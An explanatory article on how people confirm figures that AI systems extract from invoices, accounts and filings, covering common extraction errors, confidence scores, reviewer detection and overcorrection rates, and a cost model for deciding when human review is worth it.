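# Human confirmation of AI-extracted figures in financial and reporting work

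## What does it mean to have a person confirm an AI-extracted figure?

Document extraction software extracts figures from documents, such as the total on an invoice or the revenue in a company's accounts, and passes them to a ledger, a database or a report. Older systems relied on optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the image of a page into text. Many newer ones use vision-language models, which are AI models that take both images and text as input. Given a page and a list of fields, these models return the values directly and usually get them right, as Jin, Wang and colleagues explain in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026).

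Because some values are still wrong, many organisations have a person check them. The software suggests a figure, and a reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects it before anyone uses it. This suggest-then-confirm arrangement takes a lot of working time. Datarails, which sells finance software, surveyed 270 chief financial officers and found that finance teams spend 26% of the working week checking AI output of all kinds, according to ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*. Only 5% of the officers would send an AI-produced financial report to the board without human review. Datarails has a commercial interest in such answers, but Jin and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC describe something similar. They write that manual checking still accounts for most of the cost of processing a document at most financial institutions, though they give no figures.

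### Where people confirm figures

Invoices and expense claims are the most familiar examples. Microsoft sells a Payables Agent with its Business Central accounting software. The agent monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the amounts, dates and line items, matches the supplier to one on the company's list and drafts a purchase invoice. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent never posts an invoice to the accounts without a person's approval.

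The same product suggests which ledger account each invoice line belongs to. Accountants call this coding, and they also do it for bank transactions. The suggestion is a category, and a wrong one puts the money on the wrong line of the accounts even if the amount is right.

Lenders have a related task. An analyst copies a borrower's balance sheet and income statement into a standard template, and a credit model computes ratios from it. Companies that file electronic accounts with a regulator have to attach a machine-readable tag to each figure, usually in a format called XBRL. Analysts of corporate emissions pull tonnes of carbon dioxide out of sustainability reports. In an experiment on that last task, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed participants a table from a company report under a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI."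 The participants then had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect". (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's value chain.)

### From the page to the ledger

Suppose a company's accounts contain this small table.

| In thousands of dollars | This year | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,812 | 4,530 |
| Costs | 3,100 | 2,950 |
| Gross profit | 1,712 | 1,580 |

When a lender wants this year's revenue, the software first has to locate the figure by recognising the type of document, then finding the table and the right row and column. Some systems use a separate component for each job. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice system in which one component identifies the supplier, a second splits batch files into single documents, and a third turns the page into structured text that keeps the table cells separate. A language model then fills in the fields.

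Next the software reads the characters "4,812" and normalises them, which means converting them into the form the database expects. Here the result should be 4,812,000 US dollars for this financial year. The figure "4,812,000" doesn't appear on the page, because the three zeros come from the heading above the table and the year comes from the top of the column. Dates and separators also need normalising. For example, the software reads "1.250,00 EUR" correctly as one thousand two hundred and fifty euros only if it treats the comma as the decimal separator.

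Lonkar (2026) argues in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that systems should separately store the text exactly as it appears, the normalised value, and the business meaning (for instance, whether an amount is a debit, a tax or a closing balance). If a system keeps only the business meaning, a reviewer who finds a mistake cannot tell where it arose. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements of its own.

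Gosmar and Zenezini's system shows the reviewer the document beside the extracted fields and highlights the fields extracted with the least confidence. If a document has passed the automatic tests, the reviewer can confirm it quickly without looking at each field. How closely a person has checked a confirmed figure can therefore vary considerably. Lonkar proposes showing the reviewer more for each figure: the original text and its location on the page, the rule that converted it, the row and column, and the result of any arithmetic check.

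Finally, the system records what the reviewer did. Lonkar asks for the action, the time, a reason code and any later correction. Gosmar and Zenezini also have the system use each correction to rewrite the language model's instructions and apply the lesson to similar documents still in the queue. This should spread good corrections quickly, but presumably a reviewer's mistakes would spread just as fast.

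In these steps, the reviewer can establish only that the figure matches the document. If the company added up its costs wrongly, an accurate extraction will carry the mistake into the lender's model, and the reviewer will have been right to confirm the figure.

### One figure, several claims

Someone who confirms a financial figure is agreeing to several statements at once. Lonkar defines a financial fact as an entity, attribute, value, unit, period, polarity (the sign, or whether it is a debit or a credit) and evidence, and counts the fact as wrong if any applicable part is wrong. The parts for the revenue figure are as follows.

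| Part | Correct record | A wrong record |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The borrower | Its parent company |
| Item | Revenue | Gross profit |
| Value | 4,812 | 4,821 |
| Unit | Thousands of dollars | Dollars |
| Period | This year | Last year |
| Sign | Positive | Negative |
| Place in the source | Revenue row, this year's column | A different table |

Six of the seven wrong records still have the digits 4,812, so a reviewer who looks for those digits on the page will find them in all six cases.

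Electronic filing standards divide a figure in much the same way. In XBRL International's *Open Information Model 1.0* (2021), a fact has a value and a set of dimensions that identify it, chiefly the concept, entity, period and unit. The standard treats the sign as part of the value and has no separate field for the figure's location in the source. Lonkar's stricter version suits review better, since a reviewer needs to know where to look. The SEC, the US securities regulator, offers a viewer for tagged filings that lets readers filter figures by period, unit of measure, scale, and debit or credit.

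Someone reading a filing may also not see everything recorded about a figure. In Inline XBRL, a version of the format for documents that people read in a web browser, the tag around a number includes a scale, and software multiplies the displayed number by the matching power of ten. In an example from *Scale*, a help page by the filing-software vendor Certent, 123 with a scale of thousands becomes 123000 in the data. The tag also records the sign. According to XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Part 0* (2026), brackets and minus signs stay outside the tag, and a separate attribute makes the stored value negative. The browser ignores the tags, so if someone sets the wrong scale on 4,812, the page will still look correct even though the data could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

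The size of an error depends on which part of the figure the software gets wrong. Suppose a company's revenue is 4,812, reported in thousands of dollars. If the software reads 4,821, revenue is too high by $9,000, or about 0.2%. If it takes last year's 4,530, revenue is too low by $282,000, or 5.9%. If it reads thousands as single dollars, revenue of $4.8 million becomes $4,812.

Accountants call an error material if it is large or important enough to change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. A $9,000 error would usually not be material here, but it could be if a loan agreement required revenue of at least $4,815,000, because the true figure would fail the test and the figure with two swapped digits would pass it. Lonkar similarly notes that a wrong date may be a nuisance in a search index but a legal problem when it sets a filing deadline.

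### Confidence scores and the alternatives to confirmation

Many systems attach a confidence score to each suggestion to indicate how likely the figure is to be right. Some prompt the model for this score, and others calculate it from tests. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) works through an invented example, a total of 1,234.56 on a claim document. The total gets 0.30 because the exact text occurs in the source, 0.40 because it follows the label "Total Due:", 0.15 because it is a well-formed amount, and 0.15 because it falls in a plausible range. These add up to 1.00, the highest possible score, but none of the four tests checks the period, and only the range test could detect a wrong unit.

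A confidence score is not necessarily an accuracy rate. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) gives an average score of 0.781 across the fields of a set of account statements, but a manual check found no wrong fields. Read as an accuracy rate, that score would mean about a fifth of them were wrong. The check covered a single template and was not a large test. Specialists call scores calibrated when they match the actual share of correct suggestions, so that about 90 in 100 figures with a score of 0.9 are right.

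Reviewers use scores to decide what to check. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that the accounting software studied by the researchers Choi and Xie gave a score with each transaction category it proposed. Senior accountants tended to step in when the score dropped. Junior staff more often accepted the suggestion anyway, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

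A score also makes it possible to skip human review. Under auto-acceptance, which banks call straight-through processing, the software passes a suggestion on without a human check, typically when its score exceeds a threshold. Gosmar and Zenezini put the usual threshold between 80 and 90%, depending on the type of document, the supplier and the importance of the field. Anything below it goes to a person. The danger is that no one will check a wrong figure with a high score. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, considers a silently wrong figure more dangerous than a missing one, because a missing figure is easier to notice.

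The older alternative is manual entry, in which a person reads the document and types the figure, and it is slower. Gosmar and Zenezini report that in the invoice system they developed, reviewing a flagged document takes about 45 seconds, compared with around 120 seconds for fully manual processing. These figures measure only time.

Independent entry takes even more work. A second person or system reads the figure from the source without seeing the first reading, and someone resolves any disagreement. Lonkar recommends it for critical fields when researchers build the reference answers for a test. Independent entry differs from suggest-then-confirm in what the second reader knows, though people often speak of them as equivalent because both involve a second reading. A reviewer who sees "4,812" already filled in can agree without finding the row, the column and the digits, which someone typing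 into a blank field has to do.

### The four outcomes of a review

A suggestion is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or marks it as wrong, so there are four outcomes. Here they are for an invented batch of 1,000 figures, 50 of them wrong.

| | Suggestion correct (950) | Suggestion wrong (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | Correct figure kept: 931 | Error accepted: 15 |
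| Reviewer marks it wrong | Correct figure changed: 19 | Error caught: 35 |

Beck and colleagues calculate their measures from a table like this. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions the reviewer accepts, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. The detection rate is the share of wrong suggestions the reviewer catches, here the other 70%. Overcorrection is the share of correct suggestions the reviewer marks as wrong, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. Accuracy is the share of all suggestions the reviewer judges correctly, here 966 out of 1,000.

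That accuracy of 96.6% is only slightly better than the 95% a reviewer would score by accepting every figure without reading it. When errors are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of whether the reviewer catches them.

The residual error, the share of figures still wrong after review, depends on what the reviewer does next. If the reviewer corrects all 35 caught errors but replaces the 19 correct figures with wrong ones, 34 figures are wrong at the end, or 3.4%, down from 5%. The reviewer introduced more than half of those errors. A reviewer can also catch an error without correcting it. Beck and colleagues asked only half of their participants to supply the correct value after marking one as wrong. Lonkar also allows for the reviewer to pass a figure to someone else when the source is ambiguous.

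An ordinary company cannot fill in this table from its own records. For the batch above, its log would contain 946 acceptances and 54 changes, with nothing to distinguish the 15 accepted errors from the 931 correct figures. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes the ideal as users making few or no corrections before they finalise a draft, but a company would see that pattern whether the software was excellent or its reviewers had stopped reading. To find out which, it would have to recheck a sample of the figures its reviewers had accepted. Beck and colleagues did not need to do this, because experts had already established the correct value for every table and the researchers had planted the errors themselves.

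## What errors do AI systems make when they extract figures?

AI systems can make errors at any step between reading a document and recording its figures in the ledger. They may misread a character, extract the wrong figure, misinterpret a figure, leave a field empty, or return a number that isn't in the document.

### Misread characters and lost signs

Software tends to misread characters that look alike or that a poor scan has blurred. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OCR or Not?*, tested AI models on business documents at the software company SAP. In one case a model read the part number KL-840I, which ends in a capital I, as KL-8401. Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, found that models reading invoices did worst on international bank account numbers, where they confused zero with the letters O and U. Software can often work out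 a blurred word from the rest of the sentence, but the text around an account number is little help in working out a blurred digit.

This kind of failure produces amounts with a wrong digit, two swapped digits or a misplaced decimal point. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test that grades errors by severity, includes a case in which 412.5 becomes 41.25. These are visible slips, which a person can see by comparing the suggestion with the right place in the source.

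A lost minus sign is also a visible slip. Accounts often put negative numbers in brackets, and software that drops the brackets turns a loss of 1,200 into a profit of 1,200, an error of twice the figure. Lonkar's invented bank statement contains a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees. If the software recorded it as money received, the calculated balance would be 960,000 rupees too high. Moving the payment from the debit column to the credit column would have the same effect.

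### The wrong figure from the page

Software can also read a figure correctly but take it from the wrong place. In one of Shen and colleagues' documents, the correct quantity was 3, but the model returned 12 from a neighbouring row. This error is more likely when text recognition has turned the table into lines of plain text, because numbers from different cells can then appear side by side with nothing to separate them.

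Company accounts usually show two years side by side, so a model that reads the wrong column often extracts a figure for the wrong period. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models, which anyone can download and run, on SEC filings. One, Ministral-3-8B, got 93% of current-period figures right but only 65% of prior-period figures. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that found both of the percentages it needed, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years, which made a fall look like a rise.

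AI systems sometimes take figures from the wrong company's documents. In an example from *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), a model used the financial statements of Amadeus Fire, a German staffing firm, instead of those of Amadeus IT Group, which makes travel software.

### The wrong definition

An AI system can extract a figure for the right company and year that measures the wrong thing. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents*, built a system at OCBC that reads the accounts and payslips customers submit for identity and income checks. Its instructions for the "dividend" field specify dividends paid and exclude dividends declared but not yet paid, dividends received, dividends per share and stock dividends. One set of accounts could contain several of these, all labelled "dividend". Companies also use different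 names for the same item, and Han and colleagues list the inconsistent use of "revenue", "income" and "sales" as one of the three main causes of error in their system.

Emissions reports can lead to similar errors. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own sources, such as boilers and vehicles, and Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys. Scope 3 has many categories, including business travel. Software looking for total Scope 3 emissions could return the Scope 2 figure from the row above, or the figure for business travel alone.

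An AI system makes an interpretation error when it extracts a figure that appears in the source but doesn't have the meaning the field requires. Examples include figures from the wrong year or with the wrong unit.

### How one word can change a figure a thousandfold

A scale error occurs when the software misreads a unit, making the figure wrong by a power of ten. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) gives the example of a model that copied the digits of a company's revenue correctly but ignored the words "in millions" after it. The paper describes the answer as off by a factor of 1,000, although reading millions as single dollars would put it off by a factor of a million. Han and colleagues had trouble with units in several languages. Indonesian accounts, for instance, may give the unit as IDR'000, *ribuan* (thousands) or *juta* (millions), and confusing the last two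 makes an amount wrong by a factor of 1,000.

A misread digit changes only its own place in the number. If software reads the 2 in 4,812 as a 7, the figure rises by 5. If it reads the 4 as a 9, the figure about doubles. A misread unit can cause a much larger error because the unit multiplies the whole number. A misread separator can do the same. If software takes the dot in a German 16.950 (16,950 in English notation) for a decimal point, it returns just under 17.

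AI systems can also easily lose a figure's unit. A company may state the unit once, above a table or on an earlier page, and systems for long documents often pass the model only the pages that seem relevant. Han and colleagues' system removes about 70% of the pages this way. If the unit is on a removed page, the model has to guess it.

Losing one word barely lowers a text accuracy score. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen systems on pages from financial documents. MinerU2.5 scored 95.7% on a measure of how many words match the source, but got only 54% of monetary units right. Monetary units include currency symbols as well as words such as "million", so many of these errors would not have changed the size of the amount.

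When an AI system misses a heading such as "in thousands", every amount in the table is wrong by the same factor, so the costs still add up to the total and the profit margin looks normal.

### Missing and invented figures

Software may leave out a figure because it has an unexpected label. In one of Shen and colleagues' cases, a delivery note number, 4578, appeared under the heading "Supplier Detail", and the model returned an empty field. Some omissions are deliberate. Shen and colleagues told their models to skip a field if in doubt, and Han and colleagues gave a similar instruction. Such instructions should produce more blanks and fewer wrong figures.

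Language models can invent figures because they generate text that is likely in context, and a number can be likely even if it appears nowhere in the document. Jiang and colleagues describe a model that was asked about a company's current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities). The model failed to take either amount from the balance sheet and made up ratios for both years, which showed the opposite trend to the real ones.

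*Show Your Work* also included questions about figures that were not in the filing. Eight of the models answered between 78% and 99% of these correctly. The weakest, Gemma-3-12B, failed on about one in five, presumably by supplying a figure anyway.

### How often do systems get figures wrong?

The table gives the best result in each study, except for *Show Your Work*, where it gives the average across all ten models.

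| Study | Documents | System | Share correct | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Scanned payslips | PaddleOCR with MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 96.9% | Field matches the true value after normalisation |
| Han and colleagues | Scanned financial statements | PaddleOCR with MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 84.0% | Same |
| Berghaus and colleagues | 500 synthetic invoices | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | Exact match, ignoring date format and spacing |
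| Berghaus and colleagues | 350 scanned invoices | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7% | Same |
| Berghaus and colleagues | 1,000 scanned receipts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | Same |
| Shen and colleagues | About 1,000 business documents | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9% (F1) | Combines wrong and missing values |
| He and colleagues | 859 pages with 9,481 marked facts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.2% | Each fact survives transcription |
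| *Show Your Work* | SEC filings, current-period statements | Ten small open models | 79.2% | Answer matches a key |
| Jiang and colleagues | SEC filings, 2,500 questions on single passages | Fin-R1 | 57.5% | Answer is fully accurate and complete |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies tested different tasks. Han and colleagues' study is the closest to real bank work. It used 120 documents from OCBC's customer checks, about 3,000 scanned pages in English, Chinese and Indonesian, and measured the results before analysts corrected them. The paper gives two different splits between financial statements and payslips, but its accuracy figures fit 81 statements with seven fields each and 39 payslips with five. On that split, the system got 97 of 762 values wrong, 91 of them in financial statements.

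Most of the difficulty with the financial statements was in finding the right page. The system first uses text recognition to search for relevant pages, and a vision-language model then reads the images of those pages. Without the search, accuracy on the statements dropped from 84% to 52%. It was 44% when the model received the whole PDF with no preparation. Accuracy on payslips, which are one to three pages long, was still 89% without preparation.

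Berghaus and colleagues tested eight models on invoices and receipts, giving them either the image of each document or text that a separate tool, Docling, had converted from the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on scanned invoices was 92.7% with images and 63.9% with text. On receipts, it was 87.5% with images and 46.5% with text. Almost all the other models also did worse with text, although the smallest, Gemma 3 4B, did far better with text on the synthetic invoices. The OCBC result is consistent with this, since OCBC used text recognition to find pages and still showed the model the images.

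These results may overstate the models' accuracy, because the three sets of documents are public and the models may have seen them in training, as Berghaus and colleagues acknowledge. Shen and colleagues tested models on SAP's internal documents, which include many languages and complicated tables, and the models scored lower. Their F1 score combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of required values that the model returned. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 76.8% with images alone and 74.1% with text alone, and reached 78.9% with images after the researchers improved the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with text than with images. Some of the errors were harmless, since the scoring counted "002" as wrong when the correct item number was "2".

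The 97.2% reported by He and colleagues is a narrower measure, because the systems only had to transcribe a page, not choose which figure belonged in a field. The researchers also made the page images from electronic filings, so they had none of the blur or skew of a scan. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each transcription preserved the facts on the page. The paper's formula counts an omitted fact as wrong, but its instructions to the judge define accuracy over only the facts the judge found, so the published rates may not count omissions. He and colleagues conclude that numbers and monetary units are the most fragile types of fact. That is true of the weaker systems, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6% of numbers right and did worst on the names of companies and other reporting entities, at 94.0%.

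The low scores in Jiang and colleagues' study mostly reflect harder questions. They gave 17 models questions that often required calculation or judgement, and sorted the failures into thirteen types. Some are extraction errors, such as wrong units, wrong periods and invented numbers, while others involve faulty reasoning or a misunderstood question. GPT-5 with web search answered 43% of the single-passage questions fully correctly. Another 41% of its answers were accurate but incomplete, and 15% contained factual errors. Human experts got 92% fully right. Finding the right passage mattered a great deal, as it did at OCBC. When search software supplied the passages for a sample of 500 such questions, GPT-5's best score was 26%.

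Only *Show Your Work* gives a clear breakdown of extraction errors by type. Across ten small models reading filings, it counted 944 confident errors, meaning wrong answers given without any sign of doubt. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, which can change a figure a thousandfold. Another 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were the wrong item. Larger models may make a different mix of errors. The tested models also did much worse outside the main statements, with 46% accuracy on figures for business segments and 41% on numbers in running text.

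The newest large commercial model tested in the six studies is Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026. None of the studies covers the stronger models that AI companies have released since. Those models probably have lower error rates, but these results are a poor guide to how much lower, because newer and larger models were not always more accurate. In He and colleagues' test, the small Qwen3-VL-8B got 98.5% of numbers right, compared with 87.7% for the later and far larger Qwen3.5-397B and 66.8% for GPT-5.

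### Why machine errors repeat

Software applies the same procedure to every document, so if it misreads the layout of one supplier's invoice, it will probably misread that supplier's next invoice too. A person typing the figures is more likely to make scattered mistakes, through tiredness or a missed key.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices, 20 from each of 50 suppliers. A clerk who mistypes 2% of the totals leaves 20 wrong figures, spread over about 17 suppliers if the errors are random. Some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out. Now suppose software reads every total correctly except those from one supplier, whose decimal commas it ignores. It also leaves 20 wrong figures, but they all come from one supplier and are 100 times too high. Comparing this month's totals with last month's won't reveal the problem if last month's are wrong in the same way. Once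 someone notices it, though, a single change to the software can correct all 20.

A study by He and colleagues, in which financial experts reviewed 306 pages of output from six systems, found direct evidence that errors repeat. Two specialised text-reading systems, DeepSeek-OCR and MinerU2.5, mostly made the same errors repeatedly, such as turning "transferor" into "transfessor". GPT-4o and Gemma-3n made more varied mistakes, sometimes completing a sentence with words from an earlier one that began similarly. General language models may therefore be less likely to repeat the same character errors. They could still repeat an interpretation error, since an ambiguous instruction or an unfamiliar unit will be the same in every document of its kind. None of these studies counted how often an error recurred across documents from one supplier or template, so the size of the effect in accounting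 work is unknown.

Errors also seem to cluster within documents. Llama-4-Maverick got about 3% of facts wrong in He and colleagues' main test, which averaged 11 marked facts per page. If those errors had been spread at random, about 29% of pages would have contained at least one. The experts found errors on 16% of the pages they reviewed, although their sample was smaller.

In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) compared language models with a research assistant on 49 ultrasound reports, each with 185 fields to fill. The assistant averaged 98.4% accuracy, and the best model averaged 86.0%. On a few reports its accuracy fell below 65%, partly because unusual formatting set off one error after another.

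The assistant also made some errors repeatedly. A common one was to read a three-dimensional measurement correctly but fail to split it across the three fields that the database required. A person who misunderstands an instruction can repeat a mistake as consistently as software does. But in an office with several clerks, the others may have understood the instruction, whereas one extraction system may process every invoice the company receives.

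## How much does confirmation reduce the cost of errors?

Confirming figures costs money and doesn't catch every error. Whether it is worth doing depends on how often the software is wrong, how much an error costs, how many errors the reviewer catches, how many correct figures the reviewer changes by mistake, and how long each check takes.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Suppose a suggestion has a probability q of being right, and a wrong figure costs the company an amount L. If the company accepts the suggestion without a check, its expected loss is

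(1 − q)L

Now suppose a reviewer looks at the figure first, at a cost of c, which is mostly wages. The reviewer has a detection rate of d and an overcorrection rate of f. An error survives when the suggestion is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which has a probability of (1 − q)(1 − d). A new error appears when the suggestion is right and the reviewer changes it, which has a probability of qf. The expected cost with review is therefore

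c + [(1 − q)(1 − d) + qf]L

Review is worthwhile when this is less than the cost of accepting the suggestion, which simplifies to

(1 − q)dL − qfL > c

Confirmation is worthwhile only if the value of the errors the reviewer catches, minus the damage from correct figures the reviewer changes, exceeds the cost of the check.

For example, suppose the software is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors but wrongly changes 2% of correct figures. If an error costs $100 and a check costs 50 cents, accepting a figure unchecked costs $5.00 on average. Reviewing it costs $3.90, made up of 50 cents for the check and $3.40 for the errors the reviewer misses or introduces.

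If the software's accuracy improves to 98%, the same reviewer adds more errors than they remove. Without review, 2% of figures are wrong. The reviewer corrects 1.4% of all figures but introduces errors into 1.96%, so 2.56% are wrong after review. Even if the checks are free, this reviewer is worth using only when the software's accuracy is below about 97.2%.

The formula assumes that the reviewer fixes every error caught, and that a correct figure spoiled by the reviewer costs as much as one the software got wrong. The second assumption may be too pessimistic, because a reviewer who doubts a correct figure will often check it again and leave it unchanged, losing only a little time.

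Lonkar derives a simpler rule, under which review is worth its cost if q < 1 − r − c/L, where r is the residual error. Lonkar treats r as a fixed number, but in the longer formula it is (1 − q)(1 − d) + qf, so it changes with the software's accuracy. The two rules agree if a company measures r on the same kind of figures it is deciding about, but they can disagree if it measures r on one batch and applies it to another.

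Suppose a company tests the reviewer from the example above on difficult scans, where the software is right 60% of the time. After review, 13.2% of the figures are still wrong. If the company applies that rate to clean invoices, where the software is right 90% of the time, Lonkar's rule implies that review would make things worse, but the reviewer would cut the errors on those invoices from 10% to 4.8%. Lonkar notes that a practical model may need to allow for differences in skill and for errors that reviewers introduce, and a more general model in the same paper lets the loss after review vary by document.

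### A batch of 10,000 figures

So far every error has had the same cost and the same chance of being caught, but in this invented example both depend on the type of error. A batch of 10,000 figures contains 300 errors. Of these, 270 are visible slips, such as two swapped digits, which cost $20 each to fix later. The other 30 are interpretation errors, such as last year's revenue in place of this year's, which cost $5,000 each because someone makes a decision based on them. Reviewers catch 80% of the slips and 30% of the interpretation errors, and they don't change any correct figures. These rates are assumptions, and the next section gives measured ones.

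| | Visible slips | Interpretation errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Loss without review | $5,400 | $150,000 | $155,400 |
| Errors caught | 216 | 9 | 225 |
| Errors remaining | 54 | 21 | 75 |
| Loss after review | $1,080 | $105,000 | $106,080 |

Review removes 75% of the errors but only 32% of the loss. At 50 cents a figure, the checks cost $5,000 and leave the company $44,320 better off after that expense. That is a good return, but a manager who knew only the 75% figure would probably think review had saved much more.

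Most of the benefit comes from finding nine interpretation errors, which saves $45,000. Finding 216 slips saves $4,320, which is less than the checks cost. With these costs and detection rates, checking for slips alone pays only if more than about 3.1% of figures contain one, while checking for interpretation errors alone pays even if only one figure in 3,000 contains one.

The company should therefore care much more about how well its reviewers catch interpretation errors, which are expensive, than about how well they catch slips. If they caught every slip, the company would save another $1,080. If they caught 40% of the interpretation errors instead of 30%, it would save another $15,000, enough to pay for checks that cost $2.00 each instead of 50 cents. If they caught 90% of the interpretation errors, the loss after review would fall to $16,080.

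Review saves $49,320 on this batch, but putting averages into the formula gives about $116,550, based on an average cost of $518 per error and an overall catch rate of 75%. The estimate is too high because the reviewers mostly catch the cheap errors, so a company needs to estimate the saving for each type of error separately and add them up.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed costs. If an interpretation error cost $500 instead of $5,000, the net benefit of review would be $3,820. Overcorrection could matter as much. If reviewers wrongly changed 2% of the 9,700 correct figures in the batch, they would create 194 new errors, leaving 269 wrong figures instead of the original 300. The new errors would cost $3,880 at $20 each, but about $100,000 at the average of $518, twice what review had saved.

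On the other hand, the calculation may understate the value of catching an error when errors repeat. Suppose all 30 interpretation errors come from one misread template. If each has an independent 30% chance of being caught, reviewers are almost certain to catch at least one. The rest can then be fixed too, but only if reviewers report the cause as well as correcting the figure. The chances may not be independent, though, since a reviewer who misunderstands the template could miss all 30.

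### What accountants gained from AI suggestions

To study how accountants work with AI suggestions, Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed data from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI accounting tools (Murray, 2025, *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*). The field data covered hundreds of thousands of transactions and came from a company that sells such software. The surveys ran in November 2024 and March 2025, and almost all the accountants surveyed used that company's software, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes their paper at length.

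Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't and logged more billable hours. They also spent a smaller share of their time on data entry. For extensive users, that share fell by 8.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and they spent more time talking to clients and on quality assurance. Murray describes the drop as 8.5% less time on routine processing, which would be a much smaller saving, but the passage quoted from the paper gives percentage points.

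AI users also closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. The blog post calculates this as a 35% fall, from the average accountant's 21.6 days (two weeks plus 7.6 days) to 14.1. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* quotes the researchers as saying that firms using AI finish almost within two weeks of month-end, while others take over a week longer.

Choi and Xie treat more detailed records as a sign of better reporting. AI users spread transactions over 12% more ledger accounts, for instance by dividing payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. Detailed records are more useful to a reader if the entries are correct, but the number of accounts doesn't measure correctness. Software that put some meals under benefits and some under travel would also increase it.

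Experienced accountants used the software more selectively. Accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which are entries for income or costs that belong to a different period from the payment. As described in the first section, senior staff tended to step in when the software's confidence score was low, while junior staff more often accepted the suggestion anyway. CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants may also "under-utilize the AI’s suggestions", so some could be losing time redoing work the software got right. In the formula, less experienced accountants would have a lower detection rate than their seniors and get less of the time saving.

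The researchers suggest that experienced accountants may be better at interpreting the scores. But experience did not remove the problem entirely. According to MIT Sloan, accountants in general still tended to follow the software when it suggested diverging categories for uncertain transactions, even though 62% of those surveyed said they worried about errors.

AI users are very hard to compare with others because firms choose whether to use AI. A firm with many clients has more reason to buy software that saves time, and a well-run firm may both close its books quickly and adopt new tools early. Either could produce some of the 55% difference even if the AI had no effect. The groups with the most and least AI use may also have been small. MIT Sloan reports that about 10% of the accountants surveyed, or about 28 people, used AI in their daily routines, and that another 10% had never tried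 it.

Choi and Xie acknowledge the selection problem in the trial registration for *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024). They planned to recruit about 300 accountants, randomly assigning 50 to work with AI and 50 to work without it, and surveying the other 200. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the two groups of 50 would be much better evidence that the software caused it. In a pilot, participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it, according to the blog post. This result is encouraging but preliminary, and categorising a transaction is a different task from checking an extracted amount.

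The study is better evidence about time than about errors, because its main results do not include two figures the formula requires: the share of wrong suggestions that accountants caught and the share of entries still wrong afterwards.

### AI extraction with a human check, compared with manual extraction

Medical researchers have run more controlled comparisons. To write a systematic review, they extract results from dozens of published studies into a table. As in financial work, each number has to match the right group, period and unit.

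These comparisons set AI extraction plus a human check against extraction by people alone. They show whether suggest-then-confirm is better than manual entry, which is a different matter from whether the check is worth adding to the AI. If manual entry costs m per figure and leaves a share e of figures wrong, suggest-then-confirm is cheaper when

c + rL < m + eL

where r is again the residual error after review. An accurate AI system could meet this condition even if its reviewers caught nothing.

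The largest comparison is *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025). It ran two processes side by side in six ongoing reviews, covering 9,341 data items from 63 studies. In one process, a version of Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other, people did everything. The adjudicators did not know which process had produced the results they were judging.

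| | AI plus human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items wrong | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Required items found correctly (sensitivity) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Extracted items that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or roughly 17 seconds per item at an average of 148 items per study. Since it was also at least as accurate, a company in the same position would not have to choose between speed and accuracy.

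Most of the reduction was in less serious errors. The AI-assisted process left about 190 fewer wrong items than the human-only process, but only about 20 fewer major errors, a difference small enough to be chance. As in the invented batch, the improvement looks larger when errors are counted than when they are weighted by their consequences.

Missed items were the most common error in both processes. A person who checks only the values on the screen will not find an item that the software left out, because finding it requires searching the source document. Gartlehner and colleagues caution that classifying errors involved subjective judgement and that they had trouble tracking time consistently. Their preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the reference answers as "enhanced human data extraction", so those could contain human mistakes too.

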